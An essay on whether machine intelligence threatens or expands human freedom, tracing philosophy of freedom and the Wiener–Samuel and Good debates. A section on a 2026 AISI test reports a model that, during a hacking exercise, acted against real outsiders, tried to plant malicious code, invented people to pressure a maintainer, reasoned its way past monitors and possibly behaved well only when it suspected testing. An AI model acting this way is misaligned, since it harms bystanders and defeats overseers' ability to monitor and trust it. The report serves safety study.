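# Is machine intelligence a threat or a source of greater freedom? The debate from 1950 to 2026

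## The question, and three meanings of freedom

Machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do tasks that need intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem or planning a delivery route. The term means the same as "artificial intelligence" (AI), which has mostly replaced it. Since about 1950, researchers have disagreed about how machines more intelligent than people would affect human freedom. Some have expected such machines to free people from toil and disease, and perhaps from the limits of the human mind. Others have expected people to lose control of their own future.

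Superintelligence usually means a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, however terrible.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025 with more than 71,000 signatures, expresses both hope and fear in one paragraph of its preamble. It says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", then lists people's worries about superintelligence, including extinction and "losses of freedom". It doesn't define freedom, and most people don't either. The word has at least three meanings that matter here, and a machine could add to one kind of freedom while taking away another.

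### Interference, capability, domination

In the most familiar of the three senses, freedom from interference, you are free to the extent that nobody stops you from doing what you want. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known account of it in his Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), where he argued that only other people can take this freedom away. Someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air, or cannot read because of blindness, lacks an ability but has not been coerced. Poverty is a harder case. Berlin thought a man too poor to buy bread could call himself unfree only if he believed that other people had arranged things to keep him poor. On a strict reading, a machine that cured blindness would do a great deal of good but would not add to anyone's political freedom.

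Most people who hope for intelligent machines think of freedom as capability, the range of things a person is actually able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen pioneered this idea in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and others developed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote. Nobody would try to stop her, but she cannot vote because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there.

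Sen also compared two people with identical resources, one of whom has a disability. The person with the disability must spend much of her money on a wheelchair to get about, and she still cannot enter some buildings, so equal resources leave the two with unequal capability. This matters for machines because a machine is a resource. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen contrasted his view with those that equate development with rising incomes or technological advance, since what people can do also depends on things like schooling, health care and civil rights.

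Freedom from domination means that nobody has unchecked power over you, even if they never use it. Philosophers call this the republican idea of freedom, after the Roman republic and its later admirers, not the American party. Philip Pettit of Princeton is its leading modern defender. Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will. You could walk through whichever door you liked all your life and still depend on the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit holds that this is true even if the doorkeeper is benevolent.

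Republicans object only to unchecked power, so they think power over people is compatible with their freedom as long as something controls it. They differ on what that control must be. In an example of Pettit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink, but for Pettit he does not dominate her, because he acts on her instructions and answers to her. Other republicans ask instead whether publicly known rules reliably bind whoever holds the power.

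Another philosopher, Elizabeth Anderson, divides freedom in the same three ways in a chapter that Emptywheel's blog post *Freedom And Equality* summarises. Berlin divided it differently. His second concept, "positive" liberty, was the wish to be one's own master, and he distrusted what politicians had made of it. A ruler who claims to know what your "real" self wants can force you to do it and tell you that you are free.

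### The well-treated slave

The standard example for separating these ideas is a slave with a kind master. The law lets the master whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he never does, and he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, his slaves have quite a lot of it, and certainly more than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave also becomes freer as he gets better at keeping his master happy. Republicans think these conclusions are absurd, and that the definition fails to account for the master's power to do as he pleases. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

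How much capability a slave has depends on the details of his life. *Slavery, Freedom, and Sen* (Engerman, 2003) discusses Sen's comparison of slaves in the United States with some free white people, who had lower material consumption. Sen used the comparison to distinguish good outcomes from the ability to choose, since a well-fed slave may still have few options. Suppose, going beyond the historical case, that a master gives his slaves doctors, a library and permission to travel. They could then do and be far more than a free labourer who works fourteen hours a day, but the master could still take all of it back tomorrow.

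Berlin accepted something close to this. He wrote that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a wide area of personal freedom, and that "Who governs me?" is logically a different question from how far the government interferes. He thought self-government was a separate good that people may want just as deeply, so he did not regard this possibility as a defect in his definition.

Several critics of Pettit say that domination is only a roundabout name for insecurity. They argue that a kind master is objectionable only because he may stop being kind. Pettit answers that a man with an exceptionally kind master still has a master, and that the remedy is to reduce the master's power, which improving his character would not do. The two sides would probably disagree little in practice about human masters, because nobody can guarantee another person's good will for life. But the makers of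 machines hope to build good will into them, and whether people would be free under such machines has become a separate dispute.

Freedom from domination is not enough by itself either. The *Republicanism* entry describes a community in which fair and publicly known rules regulate life down to the smallest detail. Nobody there has a master, but hardly anybody has a choice about anything, and few people would want to live there.

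### The optimistic case

The optimistic case is the argument that advanced machine intelligence would, on balance, make people freer and better off. Its defenders seldom lay it out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. More intelligence lets people do more.
2. Machines can supply that intelligence.
3. The gains reach people broadly.
4. The machines do what people want.

The first premise rests on the idea that people lack much of what they want because of ignorance. This is plausible for a disease we cannot cure because we do not yet know how, but less so for the woman who cannot get to the polling station because there is no bus. The second premise is a prediction about engineering, and for most of the period since 1950 sceptics found it the easiest to doubt.

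Asking whether the gains reach people broadly repeats Sen's question about resources. A society could have excellent machines and still leave most of its members able to do no more than before. They could even be able to do less, if they lost their jobs to the machines and the proceeds went to others.

Alignment concerns the premise that the machines do what people want. Unlike the others, this premise could leave people worse off if it is false. If machines turn out less intelligent than their makers hoped, people are roughly where they started. But if highly intelligent machines pursue something other than what people want, the reasoning behind the first premise works against people, because intelligence lets the machines do more. At worst, the result is an existential risk.

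Each later dispute, from the 1950s to 2026, is about one of these premises. People who reject the optimistic case often accept most of its premises. A writer may, for example, be sure that machines will surpass us and be frightened for that reason.

The conclusion is also limited to freedom as capability. The four premises do not rule out domination. Like the slave with the library and the doctors, people could get what they wanted for years without having any way to stop the machines from doing something else.

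### Butler and Wilde

Both answers to the question are older than computers. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius" and now in *Canterbury Pieces*. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had emigrated there and had been reading Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Butler applies natural selection to machinery. He traces machines from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and observes that they have developed far faster than any animal or plant. He says people keep giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. He concludes that we are making our own successors and will in time be the inferior race.

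Butler thought that man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off under its rule than in his wild state. He reasoned that we are kind to our cattle because we depend on them, and that machines would be kind to us because they would depend on us to build, feed and repair them. But machinery already helped to make machinery, and Butler conceded that machines might one day reproduce without us, since people had every interest in bringing this about. He did not say whether machines would still be kind to us if they no longer needed us.

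The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. If anyone replies that this is impossible, Butler says, then our servitude has already begun. This is an odd conclusion when he has just promised his readers a comfortable life, unless he objected to the machines' supremacy itself, however kindly they exercised it. That is an objection to domination, made more than a century before Pettit.

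It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, because the letter includes a joke about the courtship of steam engines, and in 1865 he published the opposite view in the same newspaper. There he argued that machines are extra limbs and that it is a mistake to treat them as living rivals. An umbrella is one such limb, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. More limbs let people do more, which is the first premise of the optimistic case. But Butler noticed that these limbs cost money, so a rich man in New Zealand can go to England whenever he likes and a poor man cannot. He concluded, half in fun, that rich and poor now differ in body more than the so-called races do.

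Butler changed his mind again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, he still thought that people and machines evolve together, but now feared that machines do so at our expense, by exploiting our preference for material comfort over spiritual interests. The people of Erewhon have got rid of their machines, and a passage quoted in Maria Popova's essay, also called *Darwin Among the Machines*, explains why. The speaker fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and does not think it will ever be safe to put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine". This is a doubt about whether machines will do what people want.

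In *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891), Oscar Wilde agreed with the ancient Greeks that civilisation needs slaves, because nobody has leisure for culture unless something else does the ugly and tedious work. But he called human slavery "wrong, insecure, and demoralising" and wanted machines to take the slaves' place. Machines would work the coal mines, stoke the steamers and clean the streets while people made or read beautiful things, or just looked at the world with pleasure. Byron and Shelley had been able to live like this because they had private incomes and never worked for hire. Wilde wanted everybody to be able to live this way, which is freedom as capability.

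Wilde's condition was that the machines belong to everyone. As things stood, he wrote, one man owned a machine that did the work of five hundred, the five hundred went hungry, and the owner kept five hundred times as much as he should have. "Were that machine the property of all, every one would benefit by it." The figures are rhetorical, but Wilde said more bluntly than many later optimists that invention would not spread its own benefits. He was also wary of his own remedy. If governments gained economic power as well as political power, he expected "Industrial Tyrannies" that would leave people worse off than before. He therefore wanted the state to make and distribute useful goods but compel nobody to do anything.

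Wilde was harder on kind masters than Pettit is. He wrote that the worst slave-owners were the kind ones, because they kept the horror of the system from those who suffered it. People under a gentle authority live "like petted animals" and never notice that they are thinking other people's thoughts. The historical claim is doubtful, since Douglass, for one, understood the system perfectly well. But the idea is close to Butler's picture of humanity as the machine's dog, and it is a little surprising that Wilde never applied it to machines, perhaps because his machines only shovel and sweep. Nobody needs to ask whether a mechanical stoker has the same aims as its owner, so Wilde could assume without argument that machines do what people want. That assumption needed a defense once people imagined machines that could think.

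Fiction writers did this long before engineers could. Taylor and Dorin describe Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers who are cheaper than people. One of its scientists experiments with giving them feelings such as pain, and they rise up against their masters. In John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), by contrast, a thinking machine looks after all the basic needs of a people on a distant planet until they can no longer look after themselves, then leaves so that they will have to learn.

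## 1950 to 1960: Norbert Wiener's warning and Arthur Samuel's refutation

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out much of the theory of the modern computer, gave a talk for the BBC called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He asked his audience to assume that intelligent machines were possible and consider what would follow. Once machines began to think, he said, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" sooner or later, as Butler had imagined in *Erewhon*.

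Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this forecast. He joked that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but were probably wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In another BBC talk that year, he compared the danger to the chance that the pig or the rat might overtake us. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the forecast as "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot, who also writes on Turing, read it as "gentle mockery" with a serious edge.

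The jokes may also be satire on the intellectuals themselves. On this reading, Turing expected machines to do to educated people what earlier machines had done to manual workers, and rather looked forward to it. He imagined "child machines" that would learn from experience, and he may have hoped that individuals would teach them, with no large company or government in charge, so that power would spread. That would make the talk optimistic about freedom from domination. But Turing's reasons all concern why machines would become more able than people. He said very little about what they would do with control once they had it.

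### Wiener changes his mind

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded and named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the early 1950s he was fairly hopeful about where it would lead. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes an essay that he dates to 1952, in which Wiener saw no reason why the machine age should not be a great flourishing "of human prosperity and culture", provided that people accepted "the primacy of man over his means of production". Like Wilde's condition, this one concerns how people treat one another, not how machines behave. Wiener had already warned in 1949 that automated factories could bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if employers went on valuing workers as they did, according to a New York Times piece by John Markoff that BeyondTHC reposted.

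He was calm about the machines themselves because he thought them far simpler than a brain. He wrote that their dangers were only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and did not come from "an independent will".

By the end of the decade Wiener was much more worried. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a *Science* article based on a December 1959 lecture, argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations and become both effective and dangerous by doing so. Wiener rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. People had concluded from this belief that machines must always remain open to human interference, and had laughed at Butler for that reason. Wiener replied that Butler's machines had only power, whereas the new ones had "a certain degree of thinking and communication".

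Wiener still thought the brain far better than machines at the higher kinds of reasoning, and expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising. His warning therefore depends on machines that learn rather than on superintelligence, and his chief example was a program that played checkers (draughts).

### The checkers program

Wiener credited the program to IBM and did not name its author, Arthur Samuel, an engineer there. In 1959, Samuel had published a description of the program, which combined three techniques.

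The program looked a few moves ahead by listing its own legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its replies to those, and so on. No computer could follow every line to the end of the game, so the program stopped and gave each resulting board a score. To calculate the score, it measured several features of the board, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent and how freely its pieces could move, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. It then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. Suppose that after move A the opponent can leave the program with a score of either 3 or −2, and after move B with either 1 or 0. Move A is then worth −2 and move B is worth 0, so the program plays B, even though A could lead to the highest score, 3.

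The program also stored the board positions it encountered, each with the score it had calculated by looking ahead. If a later search ended on one of those positions, the program used the stored score. A three-move search that ended on a position already searched three moves deep was about as good as a six-move search.

Finally, the program adjusted its own weights. It scored the current board directly, then compared this with the score it got by looking ahead. The look-ahead score was usually more accurate because it took possible later moves into account. If the two differed, the program changed its weights to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score. Samuel had one copy of the program learn while playing against a copy with fixed weights. When the learner won, the other copy took over its weights.

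Samuel kept one weight fixed, the one on having more pieces than the opponent, and this gave the program a direction. The aim he set was therefore to be ahead on pieces, which in checkers is closely related to winning but not the same thing.

Samuel reported that the program could play better than he could after eight or ten hours of play. Wiener put the figure at 10 to 20 hours. He noted that such machines were still clumsy in the endgame, where a strategy that suits a crowded board stops working, but concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. He also reported that people who played against them found real originality in their tactics and even in their choice of weights.

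Samuel saw the same program as evidence that a machine does what its programmer tells it. He had chosen the features and written the rule for changing the weights. When long sessions of self-play made the program worse, he reset its largest weight. Wiener and Samuel both described the program correctly, but they meant different things by control. Samuel had lost control in the sense that he could not predict the program's moves; if he could have, it would not have beaten him. But he could still stop, inspect and correct it whenever he liked, and losing at checkers did him no harm in the meantime.

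### Criticism that comes too late

In his argument from speed, Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually. But machines already worked much faster than people, so a person might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. He gave the example of a driver who may understand cars perfectly well but whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

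The power to stop a machine is therefore not enough. Wiener compared its operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Turing had imagined keeping machines subordinate by "turning off the power at strategic moments". On Wiener's account, the difficulty is recognising those moments, and he did not suggest that the machine would resist.

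Many safety devices act faster than people. A fuse, for example, cuts the current before anyone notices a fault. Such devices weaken the claim that slow people cannot control fast machines, an objection Wiener did not discuss. However, somebody has to decide in advance what the device should react to. This is easy for an electric current but much harder for a machine that invents its own strategies, because its designer would have to foresee kinds of trouble nobody had seen before.

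Wiener also applied the point about speed to science, which moves slowly compared with the individual scientist. He wrote that fifty years of science are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist can see only a small part of what the work will lead to. He called it a "naive assumption" that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better. This was an early argument for going slowly, though it did not amount to a call to stop research.

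### Bottles, war games and wishes

Wiener's next argument was about the aims people give to machines. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it could bankrupt him by filling his warehouses with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery would be working as it should. The owner wanted profit but programmed the factory to maximize output, because more bottles had ordinarily meant more profit.

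Wiener's more frightening example was a war game. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Fighting enough real wars to train such a machine would probably wipe out humanity, so its makers would have to use a simulated war with rules for scoring victory. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, Wiener wrote, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything the country cared about, including its survival. The checkers program also relied on a stand-in for winning, a lead in pieces. That works well in checkers, but nobody has a comparable measure for nuclear war.

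Wiener found the same pattern in stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. He gets exactly that sum, as consolation from the factory where machinery has just killed his son. Wiener concluded that before using a machine we cannot interfere with, we should make sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

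This conclusion applies only when people cannot interrupt the machine in time. If they can, they can get its purpose wrong, notice, and try again. Being unable to interrupt it also matters less if they get the purpose right. Disaster requires both failures, so Wiener's two arguments are stronger together. The owner of the bottle factory chose a poor target and also found out too late. The example is slightly weak, though, because most owners would notice the unsold bottles before six months' worth had accumulated.

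### The clever slave

Wiener called his remaining argument a moral one. He said that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. We want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help us and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher in ancient Rome who belonged to a less intelligent master and must often have dominated him. He thought that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer in the same way as machines became more capable.

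Wiener's comparison reverses the usual philosophical example of the slave with a kind master. People are the masters, and the danger is that the servant ends up in charge. Wiener did not explain why intelligence and obedience conflict, but there are at least two possible reasons. One is that an intelligent slave has purposes of his own. This is certainly true of human slaves, who have lives they would rather be living, but it does not follow that it is true of intelligent machines. Researchers later distinguished how intelligent a machine is from what it aims at.

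The other reason is that a master who relies on a slave's judgement cannot also check it. If the Roman could assess the philosopher's advice, he would hardly need the philosopher. This holds even if the philosopher is loyal and has no wishes of his own, so it applies to machines much better than the first reason does. But it shows only that a master who relies on a cleverer servant can no longer supervise him closely, not that the servant will do harm.

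### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, adding "A Refutation" to Wiener's title. He agreed that machines can exceed their designers in some respects and can be dangerous, as cars are, but not that they could have originality in Wiener's sense or become a threat by acting for themselves. His central argument, extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

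Samuel allowed that a program might change its own rules, or change the way it changed them, and that one machine might design a better one. But he argued that a machine could do none of these things until somebody had told it how to proceed. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is either to believe in magic or to believe that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's argument is a strong reply to the idea that a machine might rebel, because nothing in the checkers program could have given it a wish to do anything except play checkers. His view also keeps responsibility with people, so nobody can excuse a bad decision by saying that the computer made it. Samuel did not apply his view to freedom, but it has a consequence there too. Pettit understands domination as subjection to somebody else's will, so if machines have no will, they cannot dominate anyone,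 although their owners can.

However, Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's main argument. Even if every intention in a machine comes from its programmer, the programmer may not have intended everything the machine does. Its behavior depends on both the aim people gave it and the situation it meets, and the programmer may know very little about that situation. In the bottle factory, all the intentions are the owner's. He wanted it to make as many bottles as possible. It did, and he went bankrupt, so he can do much less than before even though he has no master.

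The word "subsidiary" makes the difficulty easy to miss. A subsidiary intention is a means to an end, and a person can want an end while hating one of the means to it. The father in the story wanted £200 and would never have agreed to get it by his son's death, but he did not rule that out because it did not occur to him. A machine that is better than its programmer at finding means, as Samuel's was in checkers, will find more that did not occur to the programmer. The rules of checkers exclude every unacceptable means in advance, so a surprising move can only be good or bad, but most human activities have no such rules.

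Samuel's choice between magic and the illusion of free will leaves out this possibility. Wiener could agree that a machine has no will, as he had in the early 1950s, and still expect it to do things nobody wanted. His stories about genies may have obscured this. He used them to show that magic grants wishes literally, but Samuel answered as if Wiener had said that machines are magical.

### Samuel's verdict in 1981

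Samuel had not changed his mind by 1962, when he wrote in the article *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He described it as an attempt to hand over to machines the problems that should rightly be theirs, a modest version of the optimistic case.

In 1981 P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on Wiener's hopeful essay from the early 1950s. Samuel praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

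His drafts are less certain than that verdict. In papers he filed on 4 March, Samuel (1981) told Masani that it was difficult to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much. In one draft, he predicted that computers with a million components on a chip would soon enter many areas that Wiener had thought closed to them, and wrote that Wiener's worries would have been "greatly increased" had he foreseen this. Samuel still held that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener had used nearly the same words about human stupidity thirty years before. The two men may have agreed that people would be at fault, and disagreed only about how much damage human failings could do once built into a fast machine.

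Samuel was right about the first twenty years. Computers had been very useful and had not escaped anybody's control in a way that mattered. But this was weak evidence against Wiener, whose warning applied to machines that learn, act faster than people can follow, and do something important. Hardly any computer in 1981 did all three. Most followed fixed instructions, and people checked the results. In 1960 Wiener had reported that friends in the field expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. The chess computer Belle reached that level in 1983, so the forecast was about right, which suggests how early in the development of machine intelligence Samuel was writing.

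### A test in July 2026

Learning machines that act on their own in the world became common only in the 2020s, and a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, bears directly on the dispute between Wiener and Samuel. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 its staff gave seven AI models a hacking exercise that required breaking into a simulated network and finding a protected piece of data. They ran it 122 times. To measure the most the models could do, they left them connected to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

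AISI found no actions outside the exercise in 112 of the runs. In the other ten, it found 19 such actions, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

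Nobody had asked the model to do this, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. The task was hard, and mistakes in the instructions sometimes made it harder. In some runs, these mistakes led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. Staff had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because they assumed that alignment training made this unnecessary. This closely resembles the bottle factory. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so bad instructions are only part of the explanation.

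Wiener's worry about late criticism fits this case less well. The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the runs live, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, through a general security alarm. But the staff stopped everything within an hour of the alert, and the maintainer, working at ordinary human speed, had rejected the code. AISI thought that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

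In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements making clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation with no internet access or asked it about the situation.

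With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Wiener had blamed such failures on incomplete communication about the purpose. The prohibition usually worked, as he would have expected, but the other relevant information made no difference to what the model did, even though it could use that information correctly when asked.

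Järviniemi and colleagues think "motivated reasoning" is part of the cause. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded for bad reasons that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. It also cited the date, 2026, which was the correct date. When the researchers asked several models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found favoured "simulated", the answer that would let the task continue.

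This could make supervision harder, because people often monitor models by reading their reasoning. The researchers note that in a separate incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions look harmless. Anthropic is more confident about the AISI case. It said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, but accepted that the underlying failures may not be specific to hacking tests, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

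A weak version of Samuel's claim still holds, because people set the goal and chose the training procedure. The results also don't show that Mythos 5 had a will of its own, since it was pursuing the task people had given it. But Samuel also said that a machine derives its subsidiary intentions by rules the programmer specifies. That was true of his checkers program, in which he had chosen every feature. Nobody at Anthropic wrote a rule telling Mythos 5 to invent colleagues when it was frustrated in a hacking task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning arrives at whatever conclusion lets them finish the job, but they lacked details of the training and call their evidence indirect.

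Samuel made an exception for infrequent malfunctions, but the frequency of the behavior counts against treating the attack as one. The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, did so in 32%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the model's reasoning usually included statements that the results it was getting were fake. Both rates come from difficult hacking tasks with the filters off, so they do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also stresses that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, and counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 original runs.

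The simulated exercises also bear on Wiener's clever slave. The rate of attacks rose from 8% in Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 to 60% in the more capable Mythos 5. When those two models held back, the main reason given in their reasoning was more often a practical obstacle than concern about harm. These results support the idea that obedience gets harder to secure as intelligence rises. Anthropic's newer models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, but this is not good evidence that makers can have both intelligence and obedience, because the newer models also noted much more often than Mythos 5 (2% of runs) that somebody might be testing their alignment. The figures would be much the same if the newer models behaved well only when they thought they were being watched.

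XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their results.

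## 1962 to 1998: I. J. Good's case for an ultraintelligent machine, and why he reversed it

Irving John Good, a British statistician, agreed with Wiener that machines could surpass their makers, but in the early 1960s he wanted this to happen soon. During the Second World War he had worked on German ciphers with Turing at Bletchley Park. He also helped design a version of Colossus, an early electronic computer, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. The film-maker James Barrat links Good's later optimism to the war in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good had seen computing machines help defeat a mortal enemy, and may have hoped that cleverer ones would deal with other threats.

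Good knew early on that this might go wrong. The quotation page *Irving John Good* quotes his 1959 report on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. Once people have a good enough machine, he wrote, they can have it design a better one, an "explosion" will follow, and nobody will need to work. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to make them aim to serve human beings.

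### Educating a machine

Good's 1962 paper *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* set out the hopeful version of his case. He began with a saying he had often heard at conferences, that a computer does only what its programmer tells it "except when it goes wrong". Samuel held almost exactly this position, including the exception for malfunctions. Good thought the saying had helped explain early computers to beginners but was becoming less useful. Programs now played draughts and proved theorems, and some of their proofs were better than any their programmers would have thought of.

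His example was the theorem that a triangle AOB with two equal sides, OA and OB, has two equal base angles. Schoolbooks often prove it by drawing an extra line down the middle. The program instead compared the triangle with its mirror image, BOA. The two have the same sides and the same angle at O, so they match exactly, and the base angles must be equal. Pappus of Alexandria had found this proof in antiquity, but Good's argument required only that it would have surprised the programmers.

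Good thought building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard would be the hardest step. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, with only about a million of them in human form. Engineers could probably get from the lizard to the baby at many times the expense, and then to the baby Newton "and better" for slightly more. They would bring the machine up much as Turing had imagined, with demonstrations, rewards and punishments, and later by talking to it. They would then teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

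The comparison with evolution is shaky, because what took evolution longest need not be hardest for engineers. Good himself remarked that a small lizard cannot play draughts, which computers could already do. His claim about Newton is more plausible. Newton's brain was built much like anyone else's, so a method that produced an ordinary mind might need little improvement to produce one like Newton's.

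Good expected science to advance far faster from then on than it ever had. Medicine would make "giant strides every month", and people might play only a supporting part in research. But curing disease would lead to overpopulation, and the robots the machines designed would put people out of work. Good thought machines with the right motivation could advise governments on these problems, and would need to do so to make up for the problems their existence had created.

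Most of this concerns freedom as capability. Good said less about who would be in charge. He joked that people would take the machines' advice if it was sensible and came from "impressive status-acquiring boxes". But people who follow advice because the box looks impressive cannot check it, just as Wiener's Roman could not check the advice of his clever slave.

Good wanted somebody to control the machines. He wrote that sooner or later there should be only one of these "oracles", under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he also imagined that America and Russia would build the first two, and that the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together. He called this "a possible route to world government". It is a strange route, because the machines would choose it and neither country's citizens would have any say. Even if the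 United Nations were in control, people would need some way to control the United Nations. Wilde had already worried about governments that gained economic power on top of political power.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. The human cortex has some ten billion neurons, but he reasoned that electronic parts would work about a million times faster, so a machine might need far fewer parts. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but admitted that there might be one and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful". In that case he put his hopes in breeding human geniuses, who might then get machines past the ceiling.

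### Survival and the last invention

In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good said that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had provoked him to write his best-known paper. Hebb had proposed that brain cells learn by strengthening the connections between them. Good thought networks of artificial neurons were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

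*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The writer Vernor Vinge later quoted this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

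The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that this showed how easily highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could reach ultraintelligence for twice the cost. Much of his reply depends on this guess. If ultraintelligence cost a thousand times as much, Bowden's objection would hold for much longer.

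Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often omit the condition. Gray (2023) omits it in *The human era is ending*, an essay about machines escaping human control.

Good claimed that humanity would not survive unless it built the machine early. He made a separate claim that the machine would do all further inventing for us if we could control it. The survival claim could be true even if nobody could control the machine, in which case humanity would be doomed whether or not it built one. The machine could also be a wonderful last invention even if humanity was in no danger without it.

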